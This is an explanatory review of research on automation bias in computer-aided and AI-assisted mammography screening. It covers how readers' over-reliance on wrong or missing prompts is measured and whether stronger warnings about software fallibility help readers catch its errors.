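# Warning severity and user reliance on computer-aided diagnosis

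## What is computer-aided detection, and how is over-reliance on it measured?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks possible abnormalities on a medical image. A person, usually a radiologist, examines the image and the marks and makes the diagnosis. CAD has its longest history in mammography (X-ray imaging of the breast), where health services screen many women without symptoms to find the few with early cancer.

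Computer-aided detection software sometimes marks healthy tissue and leaves some cancers unmarked, and people who read images with it tend to repeat both kinds of mistake. An obvious remedy is to warn them that the software is fallible. Whether a warning works depends partly on how strong it is, but to judge its effect we first need to know what readers see and how to separate errors the software caused from errors they would have made anyway.

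### A reading with CAD

In screening, a reader (a radiologist or another trained person) examines a woman's mammograms and decides whether to recall her for further tests. CAD analyses the same images and places marks, or prompts, on areas that may be abnormal. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes the usual procedure. The reader first interprets the mammogram unaided, then switches on the prompts, checks whether they point to anything overlooked, and revises the first judgement if necessary.

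When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1998) approved the first such system, it reasoned that screening missed an estimated 20 cancers for every 80 it found. About half of the missed cancers showed signs that readers had overlooked, and the other half showed signs that looked benign. A prompt is well suited to the overlooked half, but it can do less about a spot that the reader has already seen and judged harmless.

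Prompts can also come earlier, appearing together with the image, as they do in many laboratory studies. A large British trial called EDITH will try both orders. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes one group in which the software looks for cancers after the human reader, and another in which readers know the software's risk rating before they start.

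### From approval to disappointment and back

The FDA approved that first system, the ImageChecker, in June 1998, citing studies in which it raised radiologists' detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. Few clinics used CAD at first, but in 2002 the US public insurance programmes raised their payments for it, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Evidence from ordinary practice was much less favourable than the early studies. Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reported that, with CAD, facilities recalled 32% more women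 and performed biopsies on 20% more, with no clear gain in early detection. Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD against 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, and cleared about 91.5% of healthy women either way. Among the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, detection was lower with CAD (83.3% against 89.6%), though Lehman and colleagues urge caution about that subgroup.

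Aids of this kind have since returned as artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from large collections of images, with better results so far. In Sweden, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported arm found 80.5% of cancers and the standard arm 73.8%, and both cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The software was also used to determine whether each mammogram got one human reader or two, so the result reflects the whole arrangement and does not show what radiologists did on the images where the software was wrong. Britain is still testing AI-supported screening, and in November 2026 NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS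 breast screening trial* announced that the EDITH trial had begun to recruit, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part.

### Where the software can be right or wrong

In an image that contains a cancer, CAD can mark the cancer, mark the wrong place, or mark nothing. It can also mark something or nothing in an image without a cancer, which makes five combinations.

| The image | What CAD does | Term | Reader error that can follow |
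|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a cancer | Marks the cancer | Correct prompt | A miss, if the reader dismisses the prompt |
| Contains a cancer | Marks only healthy tissue | Wrong prompt | A miss, if the prompt draws attention away from the cancer |
| Contains a cancer | Marks nothing | Missing prompt | A miss, if the reader takes the absence of a mark as an all-clear |
| Contains no cancer | Marks healthy tissue | Wrong prompt | A false alarm, if the reader accepts the prompt |
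| Contains no cancer | Marks nothing | Correct silence | None that CAD encourages |

A miss is a cancer that the reader reports as absent. A false alarm is a report of cancer on an image that has none. Many of these ideas began in aviation research, where failing to act because the system raised no alert is called an error of omission, and acting on a false alert is called an error of commission. Behind both is automation bias, the broader tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence.

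Real mammograms are more complicated than the table because one case can have both correct and false prompts. Alberdi and colleagues count the software's output on a cancer as correct if one prompt lands on it, however many others land on healthy tissue. The market-leading system they studied placed about two false prompts per woman in one evaluation. Results in the second row can also be misleading. If readers answer only yes or no, a reader who says "yes" because of a prompt on healthy tissue gets credit for finding a cancer they never saw.

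### Telling a worse eye from a more cautious one

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or a system finds. For a reader, it is also called the hit rate, and the miss rate is the share of cancers the reader doesn't find. Specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that the reader clears, and the false-alarm rate is the share that the reader wrongly flags. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive calls that are right.

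PPV depends heavily on prevalence, the share of images that contain a cancer. Suppose a hypothetical reader has an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. If 100 of 1,000 images contain a cancer, the reader correctly flags 80 images and wrongly flags 90, for a PPV of 47%. If only 10 of the 1,000 contain a cancer, which is closer to screening, the reader correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 99, and the PPV falls to about 7%, although the hit and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

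Sensitivity has a different weakness, which is that a reader can find every cancer by calling every image positive. Psychologists therefore use signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two kinds of thing from how readily they say yes. They assume that each image gives the reader some amount of evidence for cancer, and that the reader reports a cancer when the evidence passes a cut-off. They also assume that the evidence follows a bell curve across cancer-free images, and a bell curve of the same width but with a higher average across images with a cancer. Discriminability, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

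d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A false-alarm rate of 10% puts the cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above the cancer-free peak, and a hit rate of 80% puts it 0.84 below the cancer peak. Adding the two distances gives the gap between the peaks, which is d′. Subtracting half of d′ from the cut-off's distance above the cancer-free peak gives c. A positive c means the reader leans towards "no cancer", and a higher c means the reader is more reluctant to report cancer.

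The invented reader therefore has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Suppose that on images with wrong prompts the same reader has 65% hits and 20% false alarms. Then d′ falls to 1.23 while c is almost unchanged at 0.23. The reader has become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue but is about as willing to report a cancer as before. If instead d′ stays at 2.12 and c rises to 0.80, hits fall to about 60% and false alarms to about 3%. This reader misses more cancers than the one misled by wrong prompts, but only because they require more evidence before reporting one. A warning about CAD could change either d′ or c, and someone who looked only at misses could not tell which had changed.

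In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, 19 radiologists read the mammograms of 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that screening had missed. With CAD, which marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases, the radiologists' hit rate rose from 32% to 42% and their false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 24%. Using the formulas above, d′ is about 0.5 both with and without CAD, while c drops from 0.71 to 0.45. The exact values deserve little weight because the rates pool many readers on deliberately hard cases. Still, CAD seems to have made these radiologists readier to recall women without making them much better at choosing whom to recall.

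### Why rare cancers are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reviews the evidence for it. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The effect also occurs in trained readers. When Evans and colleagues inserted a mammogram with a known cancer into ordinary clinical reading, readers missed it 30% of the time.

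The effect persists when experimenters remove accidental key presses, though these could explain part of it, since someone who presses "absent" hundreds of times in a row will sometimes do so by mistake. Kunar favours a two-part explanation. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, and eye-tracking shows that they more often fail to look at the target at all. They also become more reluctant to report a target, which is measured as a rise in the response criterion, c.

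Low prevalence matters for any study of CAD because fewer than 1% of women who attend screening have cancer. Researchers often test readers on sets in which cancers are common, since a realistic set would need thousands of images to include enough cancers to analyse. Results from those sets may not carry over to the clinic. Kunar's experiments use a prevalence of 10%, which is low enough to produce the effect but still more than ten times the clinical rate.

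### When following the system is a mistake

Following CAD is often right, and a reader who accepts a correct prompt on an overlooked cancer is using the system as intended. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. There are two difficulties in applying these definitions.

Searching images less thoroughly when they have no prompt can be sensible on average and still cause errors. In each condition of Kunar's first experiment, volunteers saw 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which showed a cancer. Of those 100, 60 had a correct prompt, 20 had a prompt that marked the wrong place, and 20 had no prompt. Of the 900 cancer-free images, 225 had a wrong prompt and 675 had none. An image with a prompt therefore contained a cancer 26% of the time, compared with 3% for an image without one. Given this difference, a volunteer would have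 had reason to search unprompted images less thoroughly, but would probably have missed some of the 20 cancers that had no prompt.

Readers can over-rely on CAD and still perform better with it than without it. Suppose readers find 70% of cancers unaided. With Kunar's mix of prompts, they find 90% of the correctly prompted cancers and 50% of the others. They are clearly over-reliant, yet they find 74 cancers in 100, four more than before. A warning that persuaded them to disregard CAD altogether would end the over-reliance, but they would no longer find those four extra cancers. A good experiment therefore reports performance separately for correct, wrong and missing prompts, because an average can hide these differences. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British study of 50 experienced readers in which CAD had made no overall difference, and found that correct output had helped readers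 and incorrect output had hindered them.

A reader who agrees with a wrong prompt may have been misled by it, or may have found the same patch of tissue suspicious without it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this objection to studies that only count how often people agree with an AI system. Trust questionnaires do not solve the problem, since people can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

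Researchers commonly use two methods to separate over-reliance from errors that readers would have made without CAD. One is to compare readers who have CAD with readers who do not, on the same kind of image, and count only the extra errors as over-reliance. The other is to record a reader's decision before and after they see the system's advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the second method. It provides about the most direct evidence available, because it records when readers change a right answer to a wrong one. However, it cannot be used when prompts appear together with the image, and expecting advice may affect the first decision. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew that CAD would follow looked at less of the image on their first search than people who had no CAD.

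### Counting misses

Clinics discover false alarms fairly quickly because a recalled woman has further tests. A cancer that the reader overlooked is discovered only if symptoms appear or a later mammogram shows it.

Large clinical studies therefore rely on follow-up. Lehman and colleagues linked mammograms to cancer registries and counted a miss whenever a woman with a negative reading was diagnosed with cancer within 12 months, or before her next screening if that came sooner. This rule is reasonable, but it can undercount or overcount the reader's mistakes. A slow-growing cancer that the reader overlooked may not be diagnosed within the year, and some cancers that are diagnosed could not have been seen at screening. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* notes that dense tissue can mask a tumour and that other tumours develop quickly between screenings. Follow-up is also slow. EDITH's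 final analysis must wait for a second round of screening or for more than three years of follow-up.

Cancers that emerge after a negative screening are also rare. In the Swedish trial, they occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 80 to 95 women in each arm of about 53,000. A study of over-reliance would have to divide those few cases further by what the software had marked.

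Laboratory studies avoid these problems because the experimenter decides in advance which images contain cancer. Kunar pasted images of real tumours onto some mammograms from cancer-free women, so she could count every miss immediately and choose which cancers got a correct prompt. But the method is less realistic. The tumours came from only four cases, and the 20 participants in the first experiment came from a university participant pool, were about 19 years old on average, and had no training in reading mammograms. Kunar justifies using novices on the grounds that they share the same basic machinery of visual search as experts. That is plausible for how a bright red box attracts the eye, but less obviously true of the judgement that follows, when a radiologist can weigh the box against years of experience rather than a few minutes of instruction.

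## How far do wrong prompts mislead readers, including experienced radiologists?

When the software fails to mark cancers, experienced readers miss some they would otherwise have found, and in some experiments they find far fewer cancers as a result. Prompts on healthy tissue seem to do professionals less harm, though the evidence is more mixed. The earliest findings come from British readers using CAD with film mammograms, and recent experiments with AI systems have produced broadly similar results.

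### Cancers that older CAD left unmarked

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) wanted to estimate how often readers go wrong when CAD does. They used mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the CAD software, ImageChecker, had handled badly. It had marked the cancer correctly in ten cases, marked only healthy tissue in 11, and marked nothing in nine. Twenty professional readers (12 radiologists, seven radiographers and a breast clinician) read the cases with the software's output and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. In the larger British trial carried out earlier, readers with CAD had recalled 76%.

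This figure may be low because the software misled the readers or because the cancers were hard to see. Alberdi and colleagues therefore gave the same cases, without CAD, to 19 other professional readers with similar experience. The table gives the share of decisions each group got right.

| Type of case | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer with a correct prompt | 81% | 90% |
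| Cancer with prompts only on healthy tissue | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer with no prompt | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, prompts on healthy tissue | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no prompt | 94% | 88% |

Readers without CAD found more than twice as many of the cancers that CAD did not prompt as readers with CAD did. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, but a gap remained when Alberdi and colleagues excluded them (33% found with CAD, 54% without).

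The readers with CAD also cleared more of the healthy women, which suggests that part of the change was a lower willingness to recall anyone. On the cases with no prompt, by the signal detection formulas, the readers with CAD were somewhat worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue (a d′ of about 0.75, compared with 1.08 without CAD) and much more reluctant to report it (a criterion of 1.18, compared with 0.64). That fits the interpretation Alberdi and colleagues favour, that readers took the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

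Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with CAD did nine points worse even on the correctly prompted cancers, where the software should have helped if it had any effect. This difference may be due to chance, or the CAD group may have been more cautious or less skilled to begin with. If the groups started nine points apart, misplaced prompts account for only about four further points and missing prompts for about 16, so the result for missing prompts is more robust.

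Readers' past experience with the software probably made the missing prompts more dangerous. All 20 had used it in the earlier trial, in which each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unprompted cancers alongside six to 11 unprompted healthy cases. In that trial, readers could reasonably treat an unprompted case as probably healthy. In the new set, nine of the 27 unprompted cases were cancers. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although the proportion had roughly doubled.

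Patient Care reported similar evidence from another CAD-era comparison, in which CAD made almost no difference overall. Radiologists found 63.2% of cancers without it and 62% with it. On cancers that the software had marked, they found 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it, but on unmarked cancers the figure fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. The low detection rate without CAD on unmarked cancers means that the cancers CAD misses tend to be ones that radiologists find difficult anyway.

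Zheng, Swensson and colleagues (2004), in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses*, tested eight radiologists on 45 images with a mass and 65 without. The radiologists were more likely to miss masses outside the prompted areas, according to Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. Kunar and colleagues considered this a useful hint, but thought the study had too few readers and too many masses to establish what happens when cancers are rare.

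### The same errors in untrained readers

Kunar and colleagues tested volunteers without medical training to get enough data at low prevalence. In one experiment, 24 volunteers searched 5,000 mammogram images, of which 100 (2%) contained a cancer. A red box enclosed the cancer in 60 of these 100 images and marked the wrong place in 20. The other 20 had no box. The volunteers missed 5.6% of the cancers when the box enclosed them, 14.8% when it was in the wrong place and 25.8% when there was no box.

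Another 24 volunteers searched for the same kind of cancer at the same prevalence without CAD, and they missed 10.2% of cancers. Volunteers with CAD were therefore about two and a half times as likely to miss an unprompted cancer as this group was to miss a cancer. Those with CAD also rejected healthy unprompted images faster, taking 0.67 seconds on average compared with 0.93 seconds for the group without CAD.

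The results were less clear when Kunar and colleagues made the task more realistic by asking volunteers to look for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. At low prevalence, volunteers without CAD missed 20.0% of the cancers. Those with CAD missed 24.4% when it put its box in the wrong place and 16.3% when it showed no box. Judged by misses alone, CAD seems to have done little harm.

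Volunteers with CAD raised more false alarms. Those without it reported a mass on 13.1% of mass-free images, while those with it did so on 32.2% of mass-free images without a box and 47.0% of those with one. Applying the formulas to cancers and mass-free images gives a d′ of about 1.96 for the group without CAD. For the group with CAD, it is about 1.44 on unprompted images and 0.77 on wrongly prompted ones. The volunteers with CAD had become so ready to report a mass that they caught many cancers despite discriminating poorly. Some of their hits on wrongly prompted cancers were probably accidental.

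These comparisons between groups deserve some caution. When Kunar and colleagues ran the CAD task at 50% prevalence, one group of 24 raised false alarms on 45.6% of the wrongly prompted healthy images, while another group, which did only that part of the experiment, did so on 11.3%. Within each group, though, a box on healthy tissue produced more false alarms than no box. Wrong prompts also affected how the first group classified the cancers they had detected. They correctly classified 60% of the detected cancers as cancerous when the box was elsewhere, compared with 74% when there was no box.

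### Current AI and experienced screening readers

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI system on 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with the AI's prompts, while cameras tracked their eyes. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cancer-free cases in which it had marked healthy tissue.

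On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, which means a typical reader found five or six of them instead of ten. On the cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it.

A wrong prompt with a low suspicion score could reassure a reader who was already worried. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a false-positive case in which a healthy woman's mammograms had three AI prompts, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with a score of 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. Readers who were worried about a patch of tissue could have taken a score of 35 as a reason to worry less. The system displayed any region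 that scored 10 or more out of 100, so many other prompts may also have had low scores.

Every reader had AI the second time, so the order of the readings could also explain the result. If the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone over the six weeks, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues observed. The 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would be a good check, because a general reluctance to recall should have reduced detection there too.

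The eye tracking is some evidence against a general shift. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' visual search changed only where the AI was wrong. But the changes were tiny. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers went from 0.47 fixations per second to 0.44, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. It is hard to see how that alone could make a reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and, with no prompt marking it, decided it was harmless.

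### Why a missing prompt may do more harm than a false one

A competent reader can often inspect a prompt on healthy tissue and see that nothing is wrong there. If the software fails to mark an abnormality, however, the reader can correct the error only by searching the whole image as carefully as they would have done alone, and they have no sign that this image needs such a search more than any other.

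Radiologists also get far more practice at rejecting prompts, since older CAD produced about two false prompts per woman and its users had to dismiss them routinely. Diagnostic Imaging described a University of Chicago experiment in which eight radiologists read 300 cases, including 69 cancers, and then checked them against CAD. They were good at rejecting the hundreds of false prompts, but they also dismissed 70% of the correct ones. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong prompts may therefore have been a habit of discounting all prompts, which protects healthy women but puts women with cancer at risk.

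Missing prompts are rarer, and an image without a prompt usually contains no cancer. In the 5,000-image experiment by Kunar and colleagues, only 0.5% of the images without a box contained a cancer. As the software gets better at finding cancers, the absence of a prompt becomes more reassuring, and readers have fewer chances to learn that the software can miss one.

Wrong prompts may mislead professionals. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* examined 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones, and found a strong association between prompts and recall in both. Among the normal cases, readers were also more likely to recall women with larger prompts. But CAD tends to mark tissue that looks suspicious, so readers might have recalled many of these women anyway, which weakens the evidence that the prompts misled them. The experiments in which AI suggests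 a rating give better reason for concern.

### Wrong ratings, and how far experience protects

Radiologists summarise a mammogram with a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale that runs from clearly normal to highly suspicious. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign categories to 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The experimenters had actually chosen the suggestions, making the first ten correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

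Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience was an advantage only when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures are the most dramatic in the mammography literature, and they probably overstate the effect. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, and no mammogram was read without a suggestion. If the 12 wrongly rated mammograms were harder than the others, readers would have done worse on them even without AI, and inexperienced readers might have done worst of all. Choosing the exact category is also a stricter test than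 deciding whether to recall a woman. Still, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 60 points. Inexperienced radiologists in the study were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow suggestions that were too high, an error that leads to unnecessary tests.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, in three rounds at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first round, AI ratings in the second, and both ratings and heatmaps in the third. Heatmaps are coloured overlays that show which parts of the image most influenced the AI. The ratings came from a real AI system, but Pesapane and colleagues secretly shifted 30% of them by one category, a small enough change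 to remain plausible.

When the altered rating appeared before the radiologists had made their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it appeared afterwards, they abandoned a correct first judgement for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The second figure is better evidence of over-reliance because it counts changes of mind. It may also understate over-reliance, because the 180 readings appear to include some in which the first judgement was already wrong and the radiologist had no correct answer to abandon.

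With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. The heatmaps may not account for the whole drop, because the radiologists were reading the same examinations for the third time and had already had a full round to notice that some ratings looked odd. In models that adjusted for other factors, the odds of following an altered rating fell by 44%, whereas the raw counts imply a fall of a little over 60%.

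Pesapane and colleagues created the errors by altering the AI's rating after the AI had produced it. If the heatmap still reflected the original analysis, it could have clashed with the altered rating and given the radiologists a clue that something was wrong. When an AI makes its own mistake, however, the heatmap may match the incorrect rating. Pesapane also cautions in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make an incorrect assessment feel more convincing.

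More experienced radiologists were also misled less often in this experiment, though the gap was smaller than in the one by Dratsch and colleagues. The least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered ratings they saw first, and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Each group had only two people, and the difference was 25 readings against 18, so chance or one radiologist's habits could easily have produced it. Another experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found no strong differences in the direction of AI's effects between more and less experienced second readers.

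Experience seems to protect radiologists better from suggestions that are too alarming than from ones that are too reassuring. The experienced radiologists tested by Taib and colleagues coped well with wrong prompts but still missed far more of the cancers that the AI had missed. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who wrote an editorial on the experiment, on a possible reason: readers used to good performance may overlook a decline after a software update. Years of reading mammograms teach a radiologist what healthy tissue looks like, but not necessarily when a particular AI system is likely to fail.

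Readers may change their minds after seeing AI output for reasons other than bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents said they revised a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An experiment that counts only changed answers would miss that effect.

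### What the readers knew about the errors

Over-reliance would be easier to excuse, and perhaps to correct, if readers didn't know the software could fail. The experiments differed considerably in what readers were told about the software beforehand.

| Experiment | How often the software was wrong | What readers heard about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | No correct prompt on 20 of 30 cancers | The usual number of prompts and examples of inappropriate ones; nothing about the unusually high number of missed cancers |
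| Kunar and colleagues, 5,000-image experiment | No correct prompt on 40 of 100 cancers; a box on 24% of healthy images | That a cancer might have no box or lie outside it, but that the box would probably mark it |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 ratings | No warning mentioned in the abstract; ten correct suggestions came first |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 cases | No warning mentioned in the abstract |
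| Pesapane and colleagues | 60 of 200 ratings deliberately altered | Nothing about the altered ratings |

The summary of the work by Zheng and colleagues does not mention a warning either. None of these experiments compared warned and unwarned readers, so they cannot show whether a warning helps. They do show that readers can over-rely on CAD after hearing that it is fallible. The volunteers tested by Kunar and colleagues knew that prompts could be wrong or missing, and they still missed a quarter of the unprompted cancers. The British readers had seen examples of inappropriate prompts and handled those errors best, but nobody had prepared them for so many missing prompts. One small experiment cannot show whether the preparation made the difference.

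All the experiments also contained far more software errors than a clinic would see. Readers who meet an error every few cases have more chances to become suspicious, so reliance may be stronger in a clinic where the software is nearly always right. But no patient suffers from a mistake in an experiment, so some readers may take less care, which could make reliance look stronger than it would be in a clinic.

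The high error rates also mean that the losses apply only to the images on which the software fails. If an AI system misses ten cancers in 100, and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those ten, as they did in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, they would find about three fewer cancers. They could make up for this by finding three or four more among the 90 that the AI marks. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reported that radiologists with AI support detected breast cancer more accurately, but also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, where a cancer that the AI had missed would be more likely to lie.

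## Does a stronger warning help readers catch the system's errors?

A strong warning helped untrained volunteers reject prompts on healthy tissue, and in one experiment it also seems to have helped them find cancers outside the prompt. It had no detectable effect on cancers that CAD left unmarked, and a milder warning had no detectable effect on any kind of error. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports these results from three experiments at the University of Warwick, with 40 volunteers in each. Before starting, half the volunteers read about the drawbacks of CAD and half read about its benefits.

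The strong warning included an order to ignore the software. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the volunteers may have responded to the warning, the order, or both.

### What the volunteers saw and did

Kunar and Watson made their images as Kunar had, by pasting masses onto cancer-free mammograms. They used the same four cancers throughout and added four benign masses in the first experiment. A mass could appear anywhere in the breast, as long as it was easy to see when looked at directly. The prompt was a red box that appeared at the same time as the image.

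The volunteers came from the university's participant pool, had no training in reading mammograms, and were on average between 18 and 24 years old. Before the first experiment, they studied the masses on their own and learned that the cancers looked more striped or spiky. They then pointed out the mass in 24 mammograms while the experimenter watched, and classified the masses in 24 mammograms as cancerous or benign. They all learned the task in one session.

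In the experiments, volunteers pressed one key if they thought a mass was present and another if they thought it was absent. They could correct a mistaken keypress during the next image, but nobody told them whether their answers were right. They could therefore judge the boxes only by trusting the message they had read or by inspecting the boxed areas themselves.

### A mild warning

Experiment 1 used 400 images, half of them with a mass. Of the 100 images with a cancer, 60 had a box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. The 100 images with a benign mass had the same mix. Of the 200 images without a mass, 50 had a box.

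Both groups read that the red boxes "sometimes highlight where a cancer is". The benefits group also read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, while the costs group read that they were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer if it is incorrectly used". The key sentence was in bold red type, and the last page of instructions included a reminder.

The two groups did not differ significantly in misses (p = 0.32), false alarms (p = 0.71), discriminability (p = 0.44) or criterion (p = 0.99). Both groups missed the fewest masses when the box was correctly placed and the most when it was misplaced. They also raised more false alarms when a healthy image had a box. A misplaced box made volunteers more likely to find a cancer but call it benign, and the message made no difference to that error.

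The warning's wording may be part of the reason. It attributes misses to incorrect use without explaining what correct use would be, and it omits that the boxes are often wrong and can cause false alarms. A volunteer could reasonably have concluded that the danger applied to less careful people.

### A strong warning

In Experiment 2, Kunar and Watson dropped the benign masses and used 200 images, half of which contained a cancer. They rewrote both messages. The costs group now read that people can rely on CAD incorrectly and fail to search the mammogram properly. They then read, "Often the CAD cues are INCORRECT" and "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The benefits group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and that participants should use them.

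This time, the group with the strong warning missed fewer cancers than the benefits group when the box was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms when a box appeared on a healthy image. It did not miss significantly more of the cancers that the box marked correctly.

Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with rarer cancers. Volunteers saw 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer, and had up to 15 seconds for each instead of 10. One member of the benefits group pressed the "present" key on every image, so Kunar and Watson analysed data from the other 39. Volunteers who had read the strong warning again raised fewer false alarms on boxed images, but the two groups did not differ significantly in misses.

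The table compares the groups in both experiments. Kunar and Watson plot the error rates in charts and give the differences in their text as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals. (Cohen's d is unrelated to d′.) BF is the Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the results are if the messages made a difference than if they made none. A value of 1 favours neither possibility, and values below 1 favour no difference.

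| Strong warning compared with benefits message | Experiment 2 (50% of images had a cancer) | Experiment 3 (10% had a cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, wrong prompt | Fewer (d = 0.69, BF = 1.94) | No significant difference |
| Misses, missing prompt | No significant difference (d = 0.24, BF = 0.39) | No significant difference |
| Misses, correct prompt | No significant difference (d = 0.11, BF = 0.32) | No significant difference |
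| False alarms, wrong prompt | Fewer (d = 0.72, BF = 2.29) | Fewer (d = 0.96, BF = 8.65) |
| False alarms, no prompt | No significant difference (d = 0.07, BF = 0.31) | No significant difference (d = 0.49, BF = 0.78) |
| d′, wrong prompt | Higher (d = 1.15, BF = 36.09) | Higher (d = 0.90, BF = 6.01) |
| d′, missing prompt | No significant difference (d = 0.14, BF = 0.33) | No significant difference (d = 0.25, BF = 0.40) |
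| d′, correct prompt | No significant difference (d = 0.41, BF = 0.59) | Higher (d = 0.82, BF = 3.61) |

### How much the numbers can bear

The evidence that the strong warning reduced misses is weak. A d of 0.69 is a fairly large difference. In a random pair with one volunteer from each group, the one given the strong warning would have missed fewer of the wrongly prompted cancers about 69% of the time. But with only 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05, which is almost no effect, to 1.3, which is a very large one. The Bayes factor of 1.94 means the results are only about twice as likely if the messages made a difference as if they didn't. Someone who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely should then be about 66% confident that there was a difference.

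Kunar and Watson also ran several follow-up tests and do not report correcting for multiple comparisons. They compared misses for three kinds of prompt, so a common correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the result for wrong prompts (p = 0.04) would no longer be significant. The same correction for two tests would lower the threshold to 0.025. The fall in false alarms in Experiment 2 (p = 0.03) would narrowly miss it, but the fall in Experiment 3 (p = 0.005) would still be significant. They did not preregister the study, so outsiders cannot check which analyses they had planned, but they did set the number of participants in advance and put their data online.

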